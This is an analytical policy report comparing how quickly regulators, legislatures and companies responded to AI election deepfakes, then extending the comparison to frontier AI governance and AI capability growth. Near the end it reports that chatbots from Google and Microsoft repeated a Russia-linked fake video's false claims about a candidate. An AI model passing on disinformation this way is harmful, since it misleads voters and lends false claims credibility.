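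Only six companies responded every time: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Google gave Warner details of its spending on media literacy and fact-checking. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but didn't explain what they did. That July, X's owner shared the fake Kamala Harris ad without the parody label. In August, Grok's new image generator, available through X, was making pictures of Trump and Harris with few limits.

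The center did not check companies' accounts of their work, so its ratings measure how well companies reported more than what they did. But publishing those accounts was itself one of the eight commitments, and the easiest for an outsider to check. Most signatories kept it only in part.

Companies made the clearest progress on watermarks and metadata, which several of them now build into their tools. They did less to prevent people from making deceptive content. Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the accord, but in the tests of 2025 and 2026, tools from all three produced realistic pictures of politicians or false election evidence. This did not technically break the accord, which covered only the 2024 elections.

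No comparable joint pledge seems to have replaced it for the midterms. Warner wrote to technology companies again in March 2026 with a list of recommended measures. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that by June only those three companies had published election plans that covered their own generative AI. Anthropic's models don't generate pictures, audio or video. Meta's plan covered labels on ads and posts but not the safeguards in Meta AI. Microsoft had not updated its commitments from the previous election, and xAI had no clear election policy.

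## The response times compared

The time from the first well-known fake to the adoption of a measure ranged from 18 days to almost two years in the eight cases. The table has ten rows because India and the European Union each issued advice first and adopted binding rules later.

California's AB 2839 represents the American states because its dates are known to the day. Its timing was also fairly typical, at just under eight months after the fake Biden call of January 2024. By the dates in Public Citizen's tracker, 28 states passed their first deepfake law after that call, with a median delay of seven to eight months.

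| Measure | Incident | Adopted | Days from incident to adoption | In force | First enforcement | Days from adoption to next main vote | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEC guidance on AI ads | Republican AI ad, 25 April 2023 | 19 September 2024 | 513 | 26 September 2024, not binding | None known | 47 | Unchanged, but the FEC had no quorum |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | Fake Biden call, 21 January 2024 | 8 February 2024 | 18 | 8 February 2024 | No FCC penalty known | 271 | In force, with a request for an exemption pending |
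| California's AB 2839 | Fake Biden call, 21 January 2024 | 17 September 2024 | 240 | 17 September 2024 | None known | 49 | Struck down |
| South Korea's 90-day ban | Fake endorsements before the vote of 1 June 2022 | 20 December 2023 | 567 | 29 January 2024 | By 16 February 2024 | 112 | In force, with a court challenge pending |
| Brazil's deepfake ban | None | 27 February 2024 | | In time for the 2024 campaign | 2024 campaign, no exact date | 222 | Narrowed |
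| India's directive to parties | Fake film-star endorsements, April 2024 | 6 May 2024 | Up to 35 | Not binding | None known | Voting had begun | Later advice added labels |
| India's rules on synthetic media | Fake film-star endorsements, April 2024 | 10 February 2026 | Up to 680 | 20 February 2026 | No dated case | More than 33 | In force, with takedown powers under challenge |
| EU election guidelines | Slovak recording, 28 September 2023 | 26 March 2024 | 180 | Not binding | None | 72 | Still in place |
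| EU AI Act, labelling of deepfakes | Slovak recording, 28 September 2023 | 13 June 2024 | 259 | 2 August 2026 | None known | Missed the vote by 4 days | In force |
| Meta's labels on ordinary posts | Altered Biden video, May 2023 | 5 April 2024 | 310 to 340 | May 2024 | By 1 July 2024 | 214 | Weakened |

The measures usually took effect soon after adoption. The FCC's ruling and California's law took effect the same day, India's rules after 10 days, and South Korea's ban after 40 days. The AI Act's labelling duties took 780 days.

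The enforcement column has the fewest entries, and only South Korea clearly began enforcement within weeks. The Korea Times' count of 129 violations covers the first 19 days of the ban. The wording of the law helps explain this speed. Verfassungsblog's *Every Fake You Make* (2024) points out that Korean prosecutors don't have to prove that a deepfake caused harm or was likely to. Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods requires proof of probable harm, and it had produced no criminal convictions by October 2024.

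The FCC adopted its ruling fastest, but its penalties over the Biden call were based on older caller ID rules. These included the call-authentication rules it applied to Lingo Telecom, which it had never before used to bring a case, according to Dori (2024) in *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls*.

### Reinterpretations, new rules and company policies

Four of the ten measures explain how existing law applies to AI: the FEC's guidance, the FCC's ruling, India's directive and the EU guidelines. Five are new rules, and one, Meta's, is a change of company policy. The last row below adds six policies, from TikTok, Google, Meta (on ads), YouTube, OpenAI and Midjourney, to make the comparison fairer to the companies.

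| Kind of action | Days from incident to adoption | Months from the release of ElevenLabs' voice cloning to adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpreting an existing rule | 18 to 513, median about 100 | 13 to 20, median 15 |
| Writing a new rule | 240 to 680, median 413 | 11 to 37, median 17 |
| Changing a company policy | About 325, one case only | 2 to 15, median 10 |

After an incident, institutions typically reinterpreted existing rules about four times as fast as they made new ones. The median for new rules leaves out Brazil, which had no single incident to count from. It also understates how long the European Union took, because the Commission proposed the AI Act more than two years before the Slovak recording. The 259 days counted for the EU cover only the end of a process that took 1,149 days.

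Most of the companies acted without waiting for an incident, and they put their policies into effect fairly quickly. For the five policies with usable dates for both being announced and taking effect, the wait between the two ranged from zero days at OpenAI to 125 days at YouTube, with a median of 64.

### Counting from the release of a tool

Measuring response times from a tool's release changes their order a great deal. The table below measures them from January 2023, when ElevenLabs opened its voice cloning to the public. It also shows how many of the eight major voice, image and video releases listed earlier came between each incident and the response.

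| Measure | Place, counted from the incident | Place, counted from the tool's release | Major releases between incident and adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| India's directive | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| EU guidelines | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| California's AB 2839 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 5 | 7 | 0 or 1 |
| Meta's labels | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| FEC guidance | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| South Korea's ban | 8 | 1 | 3 |
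| India's rules | 9 | 10 | 4 or 5 |
| Brazil's ban | | 3 | 2, counted from ElevenLabs' release |

South Korea moves from eighth place to first. Its legislators took 567 days to act on the fake endorsements of 2022. But those fakes appeared seven months before ElevenLabs opened its service, so the country had a warning before voice cloning and realistic AI pictures reached the public.

The gaps between institutions also shrink when response times are counted from the tool's release rather than from an incident. By that count, the slowest of these measures took little more than three times as long as the fastest, instead of almost 38 times as long.

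Measuring every response from the same tool's release ranks the institutions by the dates their measures appeared. Starting from Midjourney's March 2023 release instead would shorten every response time by two months and leave the ranking unchanged. This method is useful for estimating how long voters went without a measure, but it is a poor test of which institution worked fastest.

None of the eight tools came out between July 2023 and May 2024, so any response that began and ended in those months has a release count of zero. The list doesn't include smaller upgrades from that period. Some entries in the table are uncertain because Luma's Dream Machine and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 each came out in the same month as a measure.

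The AI Act looks much slower if response time is counted to the date a rule took effect. Five major releases came between the Slovak recording and August 2026, when the Act's labelling duties began to apply. All eight major releases came after the Commission proposed the Act.

### Legal authority

The best evidence that existing authority helps institutions respond faster comes from the FCC, because it tried two measures in the same year under the same chair. The agency had clear power to issue its robocall ruling, which passed unanimously. Its power to adopt the broadcast proposal was doubtful, and the proposal never became a rule. The period for replies to public comments ran until 11 October 2024, 25 days before the election. Neenan (2024) reported in *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election* that by then Brendan Carr, the agency's senior Republican, didn't expect new rules before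 the vote.

However, the FCC could not adopt new rules based on the inquiry it had opened in November 2023, because that inquiry was not a formal proposal, according to Cooley's *FCC* (2024), a law firm's alert. The agency could only clarify its existing rules, so its ruling added little to them.

The FEC fits the same pattern, since most of its commissioners doubted they had the authority to do more. But institutions that have the authority can also be slow to start. South Korea's National Assembly could have passed its ban at any time after the 2022 elections, but its committee did nothing on the subject for at least 518 days.

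### Incidents and public attention

The fake New Hampshire calls probably hurried the last stage of the FCC's response, but its inquiry was already more than two months old when they went out. According to Cooley, the ruling doesn't mention the calls, although one commissioner, Geoffrey Starks, discussed them in a separate statement.

Elsewhere, incidents had less effect. The European Commission did not open a consultation until 133 days after the Slovak recording. Brazil's court and TikTok adopted rules without responding to any particular fake.

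Punctuated equilibrium is a theory in political science that policy changes little for long periods and then a great deal at once when public attention shifts. *Building a Better Speed Trap* says scholars have used it to explain why some policies spread rapidly among the American states while others spread very slowly. State deepfake laws look like a good example, since no state passed its first one between 2020 and 2022 and 16 did in 2024. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) reports a similar surge in 2024 among 319 bills on sexual as well as political deepfakes.

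The Biden call can't take all the credit for that surge, because a presidential election was coming and the tools had just become cheap.

Public attention may also have less effect on how fast a policy is adopted when the subject is complicated. *Policy Diffusion Speed* found this in a large database of state policies, though the result varied considerably between the collections of policies in the database. The FCC's experience is consistent with this finding. It is simpler to decide whether a cloned voice counts as "artificial" than to decide which edits to a television ad count as AI-generated content.

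American law lets federal agencies skip public comment on a rule if they have "good cause", such as an urgent need to respond to a crisis. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed major rules that took effect before agencies had completed the usual process. Agencies cited good cause for about 71 per cent of them, and use of the exception peaked during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021. Neither the FEC nor the FCC used the exception to regulate AI ads.

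### Deadlines

Brazil's fixed calendar helped its electoral court finish the rules early. The court beat its 5 March deadline by seven days in 2024 and three in 2026, more than 200 days before the first round in both years.

Brazil's deadline has an effect that an election date alone does not, because it applies to the rule-makers and falls seven months before the vote. The FEC and California's governor also knew when Americans would vote, but they acted 47 and 49 days beforehand.

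A fixed calendar doesn't guarantee that the rules will be clear before an election. The Brazilian court didn't settle what counted as a deepfake until 33 days before the 2026 election. Legislative calendars also delayed action in American states whose legislatures weren't due to meet until 2025.

### How many people have to agree

The European Commission published its guidelines 47 days after opening the consultation, but the AI Act, which also needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the national governments, took more than three years. Companies, which need no outside agreement, had the shortest median response time when measured from the release of voice cloning.

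But agreement mattered more than the number of people involved. South Korea's Assembly, which has hundreds of members, adopted its ban within 49 days of the committee's first discussions. The FEC, which has six members, took 434 days to answer Public Citizen's second petition. Either party could block a decision at the FEC, whereas the Korean legislators had reached a compromise that nobody on the subcommittee opposed.

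Meta could have rewritten its policy within a day, but it took about 11 months after the altered Biden video appeared. That included all 60 days it had to answer its Oversight Board. The delay suggests that response time depended on willingness to act as well as the ability to act quickly.

### Free speech

Constitutional limits had more influence on which measures survived than on how fast institutions adopted them. California passed AB 2839 at about the usual pace for a state, and a judge blocked most of it 15 days later.

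These limits may also have kept some states from acting. In *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, Ryan (2026) counts 48 states with laws on pornographic deepfakes but only 33 with laws on political ones, including Massachusetts and Hawaii, whose laws no longer apply. Fear of free-speech lawsuits could explain this gap, but there are other possible reasons. Sexual deepfakes have more obvious victims, and hardly any politician wants to defend them. Legislators may also have been less eager to restrict a campaign tool they might use themselves.

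Minnesota's ban covers even labelled deepfakes, which should have made it easier to challenge in court than most state laws. Yet it stayed enforceable through two federal elections, and no court ruled on whether it was constitutional during that time.

### What ten measures can't settle

With ten measures and five explanations, almost any account will have some evidence in its favour. The measures also aren't independent, because the Biden call influenced several of them and institutions copied each other's definitions.

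A bigger problem is that the table includes only cases where an institution acted. Iraq held an election in 2025 without any rules on AI-generated content, so it has no response time. Similarly, the states' median of seven to eight months covers only the 28 that passed a first law after the Biden call. Another 17 still had no law in June 2026. But it took 18 months for half of all 45 states without a law at the time of the call to pass one.

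The medians also give every adoption equal weight, whether it is a Korean ban that carries up to seven years in prison or FEC guidance that binds nobody. Small choices about dates can change the ranking, too. If the response time for India's directive were measured from the governing party's request instead of from the fake videos, it would fall to seven days and India would rank ahead of the FCC.

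These weaknesses affect the finer rankings most. The gap between reinterpreting a rule and writing one is believable because it is large and because drafting and consultation take time. The FEC is the exception, since it took more than a year to adopt guidance that imposed no new obligations.

### How long ordinary rules and laws take

Most of these responses were fast by the standards of American government. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) found that 16 important rules from four agencies took about four years on average, ranging from roughly one year to nearly 14. GAO warned that its sample did not represent all rules. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a Public Citizen study which found that rules with a large economic effect took about two and a half years on average. Rules took more than four years when the agency began by asking for ideas before it had a proposal.

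The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a much shorter figure. The median rule took 401 days from the first notice to final publication, and 46 per cent took less than a year from the proposal. The figures differ partly because GAO counted from when an agency began work, while Cato counted from the first public notice, which leaves out earlier drafting. A median is also less sensitive than an average to a few rules that take a decade.

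The FEC was also slow to require online ads to say who had paid for them. It began work on the rule in 2011, and *Federal Elections — Campaign Finance — FEC Updates Online Ad Disclaimer Rules* (2023), a Harvard Law Review article, recounts the delays that followed. After five years there was still no new rule, and the existing rules, designed for websites, were increasingly out of date as apps and smart devices spread. The agency asked for comments twice more, then deadlocked before the 2018 midterms. In November 2022 it cancelled a vote on a broad version, released a narrower one and passed it three days later.

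That took 11 years, so 434 days for the AI petition was quick for the FEC. The comparison makes the FEC look faster than it should, however, because only the older process ended in a binding regulation.

State laws on political deepfakes also spread unusually fast. DellaVigna and Kim's *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (2025) tracked 602 policies from the 1950s to 2020. In the earliest decades of that period, a state that had not yet adopted a given policy had about a 3 per cent chance of doing so in any one year. By the 2010s the chance was about 5 per cent. For political deepfake laws, it was about 11 per cent a year from 2020 to June 2026, based on Public Citizen's dates. In 2024 alone, 16 of the 45 states without such a law passed one, or 36 per cent.

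The comparison is rough, but the difference is hard to dismiss. DellaVigna and Kim found that the recent acceleration mostly involved policies that reached no more than 20 states. Policies that spread to more states, which are more likely to have bipartisan support, had not sped up. The difference is more striking because deepfake laws have bipartisan support and reached more than 20 states within six years of the first one.

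States have moved faster when the federal government offered them money. Congress created Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, in 1965, and the federal government offered to cover at least half the cost. Twenty-six states joined within a year. It took six years for the same number of states to pass political deepfake laws, from Texas in 2019 to the 26th state in June 2025.

Election dates are a much harder standard to meet. At Cato's median pace for a federal rule, an agency would have had to publish its first notice by about 1 October 2023 to finish by the presidential election of 5 November 2024. That was nearly four months before the fake Biden call. The FCC released its proposal on broadcast ads in July 2024 and, at that pace, would have finished at the end of August 2025.

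## What the election record says about governing faster AI

Elections look like an easy test of whether institutions can keep up with AI. Officials usually know the date of a vote months or years ahead. Election commissions, courts and communications regulators already existed. Most people can picture a fake recording of a candidate and the harm it might do. In the American states that passed deepfake laws, legislators from both parties supported them. If institutions were still often late, they may well be later with AI that helps people attack computer networks or design viruses, where there is no polling day to set a deadline and it is often unclear who is in charge.

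The argument matters most if AI is about to speed up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that if AI could accelerate research, including research on AI itself, it could bring a century of technological progress within a few years, and hard-to-reverse decisions would follow in quick succession. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI. They also list setting up new norms, laws and institutions, for instance on the rights of digital beings.

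MacAskill illustrates the problem by imagining a century of events squeezed into ten years, while people still make decisions at their usual speed. The Manhattan Project would then start three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last little more than a day. On the same scale, the 240 days between the fake Biden call and California's AB 2839 would contain about six and a half years of change.

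The election record only partly supports this argument. Brazil and South Korea had their bans in force before polling day, so institutions weren't always late. Election rules also face two problems that rules in other fields, such as one on who may order synthetic DNA, would not. American courts protect political speech especially strongly, and the legislators who write the rules are candidates who may want to use the tools themselves.

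### Pressure, crises and haste

Some institutions may have been slow because little was going wrong. The audits of 2024 found few harmful fakes, and an agency that took 434 days might have acted faster if the problem had been more visible. The 2026 midterms partly tested this explanation, because advertisers spent $187 million on AI-generated ads. Congress still passed no law, and the FEC had no quorum. But nobody has shown that those ads changed votes, so the pressure to act may still have been weak. The state laws are evidence against this explanation, since 16 states passed their first deepfake law in 2024, when most of the harm was still hypothetical.

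A real crisis can bring action much sooner. The FCC acted 18 days after the Biden call. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a financial example. It is by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also audited 2024's election deepfakes. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which pause trading when a price moves too far. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved the first ones for individual shares 35 days after the crash.

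The example is encouraging, but the regulator was extending a method that the exchanges had used for the whole market since the 1980s. The exchanges could also cancel the most absurd trades afterwards. A voter who stayed at home because of a fake call usually can't vote later. Waiting for a crisis makes sense only if society can recover from the first one, and some of the disasters that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse would be far harder to undo.

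Fast action can also produce bad rules. A judge blocked most of AB 2839 within about two weeks, and India dropped its requirement to get permission before releasing AI models just as quickly. India's advisory is stronger evidence against acting fast, because consultation would probably have exposed its problems. California's legislature had spent months on its bill, and the judge mainly objected to whose speech it restricted and how much. More drafting time would have helped only if the drafters had wanted a narrower law.

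Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that drastic interventions designed for a superintelligence nobody can control would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary, though very important, technology. Their argument is a good reason to avoid measures that are hard to undo, but a weaker objection to temporary measures or to requirements that companies report what they know.

### Slow diffusion and the pacing problem

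Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the speed of AI research is the right thing to measure. They distinguish between developing new methods, building products with them, and the slower process of people and organisations adopting those products. They expect the largest effects to take decades, and their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, the gains barely appeared in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. They similarly point out that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

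If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions have more time than charts of AI progress suggest. The record of campaigns partly supports this. Consultants held back for fear of annoying voters, and AI ads surged most of a year after the tools for making people talk on video appeared. But the delay was about a year rather than decades. A factory owner had to move walls and retrain workers, while the magician who made the Biden recording needed 20 minutes and a dollar. The obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe mostly slow down organisations that need AI to be reliable, and someone making a fake can throw away the failures.

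According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review recent work, the essay's argument applies to overly aggressive safety laws but not to laws on present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes. So someone can accept the view of AI as a normal technology and still think the FEC should have moved faster.

The legal scholar Gary Marchant has defended a strong version of the pacing problem, but state deepfake laws don't fit his claim that legal institutions are slowing down. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian law professor Lyria Bennett Moses divides the complaint into four problems. A new technology may need its own rules. It may also leave unclear how an old rule applies, make the rule cover too much or too little, or make it pointless.

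Her account explains the gap between the FCC and the FEC better than the idea of a race between law and technology does. Both agencies had to decide how an old statute applied to the same technology, but the FEC's was harder to extend to it. One clear sentence from Congress might have helped the FEC a lot, while speeding up government in general would have made little difference to it.

### How far AI could move in 14 months

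If an AI capability keeps doubling every D months and a response takes R months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(R/D) in the meantime. In the election cases, the median new rule took about 14 months from incident to adoption, so R is about 14.

For D, the most widely quoted figures come from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher writes that time horizons on software tasks doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 through 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot, and reports that exponential growth continued for some abilities in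 the November 2026 update.

| Response | Time taken | Growth if D is 7 months | Growth if D is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on AI voices | 18 days | 1.06 times | 1.1 times |
| Median reinterpretation of an existing rule | About 100 days | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| Median new rule | About 14 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| AI Act's deepfake labels, from proposal to application | 1,929 days | About 530 times | About 59,000 times |

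When AI capability doubles every seven months, a legislature that takes 14 months to pass a law faces a technology four times as capable as the one it set out to regulate. If the doubling time falls to four months, the legislature has to finish in eight months to keep the gap from growing. An agency that can reinterpret an existing rule in about 100 days finishes before capability doubles once in either case.

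The last row shows why the formula should not be taken literally. Nobody knows what it would mean for an AI system to be 59,000 times as capable. METR's curve has several other weaknesses as a guide to regulation.

The first is that it doesn't measure deepfakes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria that a computer can check. METR found that time horizons in other fields grew similarly but were at very different levels, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Other quantities can also grow much faster or slower. Spending on AI-generated campaign ads doubled about every two months between the 2024 and 2026 elections, though it started from almost nothing. Major releases of voice, image and video tools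 paused for almost a year from mid-2023.

Equal percentage increases in AI time horizons don't always represent equal increases in task difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

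The newest measurements are the least certain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. Cotra reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. This uncertainty affects the growth calculation less, because the calculation uses the doubling time, D, and not the time horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If D were 10 per cent above or below four months, growth over 14 months would be between 9 and 15 times.

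It is less clear whether progress on tests carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's curve with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, D for practical work is longer than four months and institutions have more time. Four months of data from one company can't settle the question. Outsiders made the extrapolations, so METR isn't responsible for all of the gap.

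*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, warns that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models to be useful. But the best models had risen from "clearly below the bar" on that task to "borderline above the bar" in a year. A regulator who relied on one curve would have missed both the models' weakness at designing evaluations and their improvement.

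### Comparisons with frontier AI

The most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier AI, have no fixed deadline comparable to polling day, and the United States had no dedicated regulator for them. Governments have still acted on them in ways that resemble the election cases.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Like the FCC, the department applied an existing power to something new. The order is the clearest evidence that a government can act at once against a frontier developer, but it provides little evidence of whether the government can act well. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any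 licensing requirement. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models.

New laws have taken longer. California's governor vetoed a broader frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, a year later. Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected whistleblowers and required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the act takes effect only on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

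These times are not much longer than those for election deepfakes, which counts against the claim that institutions would respond later in every other area. But fewer states acted on frontier AI. By the end of 2026, 31 states had enacted laws on political deepfakes, while three (California, New York and Illinois) had comparable laws on frontier AI. Speed alone doesn't explain that gap, because frontier AI matters less to legislatures in states with no AI developer nearby.

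SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require AI developers to disclose information. This is a sensible answer to Collingridge's dilemma, since governments can ask for evidence of danger before they know enough to restrict anything. The reports help only if someone with the power to act on them reads them.

The European Union passed its rules on high-risk AI before most governments had any, then postponed the main ones by 16 months. A capability that doubles every four months would grow 16-fold in that time. But the rules might have achieved little on the original date, because the slowest part of the work, preparing the technical standards and national authorities they depend on, wasn't finished.

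### When institutions lose capacity

The growth calculation treats the response time as fixed while the technology improves, but in the United States, parts of the government became less able to respond. The clearest case is the FEC, which lost its quorum. The network that warned states and companies about foreign interference also weakened. In February 2025, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. That August, the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had reported on AI in foreign operations before the 2024 election.

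Three weeks before the 2026 midterms, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that federal cooperation with state and industry partners was weakening. Meanwhile, AI was giving foreign operatives cheaper ways to make and spread deceptive messages. The report relies on accounts from people who described getting less help, and it doesn't show that any particular fake succeeded as a result.

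Such cooperation is meant for incidents like one that occurred the following week. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico of misconduct. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes the video as linked to Russia and probably AI-generated. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated the video's claims to users.

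Texas's ban on deceptive deepfakes was in force that day, but a Texas prosecutor can do very little about an operation run from Russia, and the ban covers videos rather than a chatbot's written summary of one. Quick contact between intelligence officials, the state and the two companies would probably have helped more than a stricter law.

### Ways to respond sooner

Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* making better use of what she calls an adaptation buffer, the period between the first AI system with a dangerous ability and the time when almost anyone can have that ability. She argues that trying to keep such abilities from everyone permanently would be intrusive and futile, because the cost of copying them falls so quickly. She says societies should use the buffer to strengthen their defences, and can lengthen it by slightly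 delaying the wide release of new capabilities or by forecasting them more precisely. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as necessary alongside limits on the technology.

Toner has cyberattacks and biological weapons in mind, but the idea also applies to election media. OpenAI demonstrated Sora in February 2024, and Luma released a comparable tool to the public that June. That left a buffer of about four months, which was long enough to reinterpret an existing rule but much too short to adopt a typical new one. South Korea had a longer warning from the fake endorsements of 2022, but its legislators did not take up the subject until late 2023. Toner warns that the approach may fail if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together.

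Legislators can use a short buffer to grant powers in advance. The FCC's ruling and the European Commission's election guidelines both relied on authority that legislators had granted before anyone needed it for AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later defence of the normal-technology view from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that governments that fail to prepare will have to take extraordinary measures that are "more onerous and less effective". The order against Anthropic could be an early example of such a measure.

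Officials could use a broad power for purposes other than the intended one. India's three-hour takedown deadline, which covers far more than deepfakes, has already raised this concern. A power granted in advance is safer if it specifies the harm it covers and if orders issued under it expire within days unless a court confirms them. It also has to belong to an institution that can make decisions, which the FEC could not do during the midterms.

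Expiry dates on whole laws have a poorer record. Massachusetts let its deepfake law expire after 73 days and had no replacement in time for the midterms. Brazil's approach works better, because the electoral court has to revisit its rules before each election and the existing text stays in place until it does. A compulsory review gives legislators much the same chance as an expiry date to act early and correct mistakes later, without leaving a gap if they can't agree.

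Permanent monitoring would help people notice fakes sooner. South Korea has gone furthest with it, but foreign platforms were slow to delete the illegal posts its officials found. Monitoring is also costly, and a government that watches political posts all year can easily start watching its critics. Publishing every removal request, with the reason for it, would at least let outsiders check them.

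Rehearsals are the cheapest of these proposals and restrict nobody's speech. In December 2023, Arizona's secretary of state ran an exercise in which election officials practiced responding to deepfakes, and the European Commission held its stress test with platforms in April 2024. No published study seems to have measured whether such exercises make a later response faster, but they can expose problems that written plans miss. For example, an exercise in Slovakia in summer 2023 might have revealed that the silence period before the vote would make a late fake harder to rebut.
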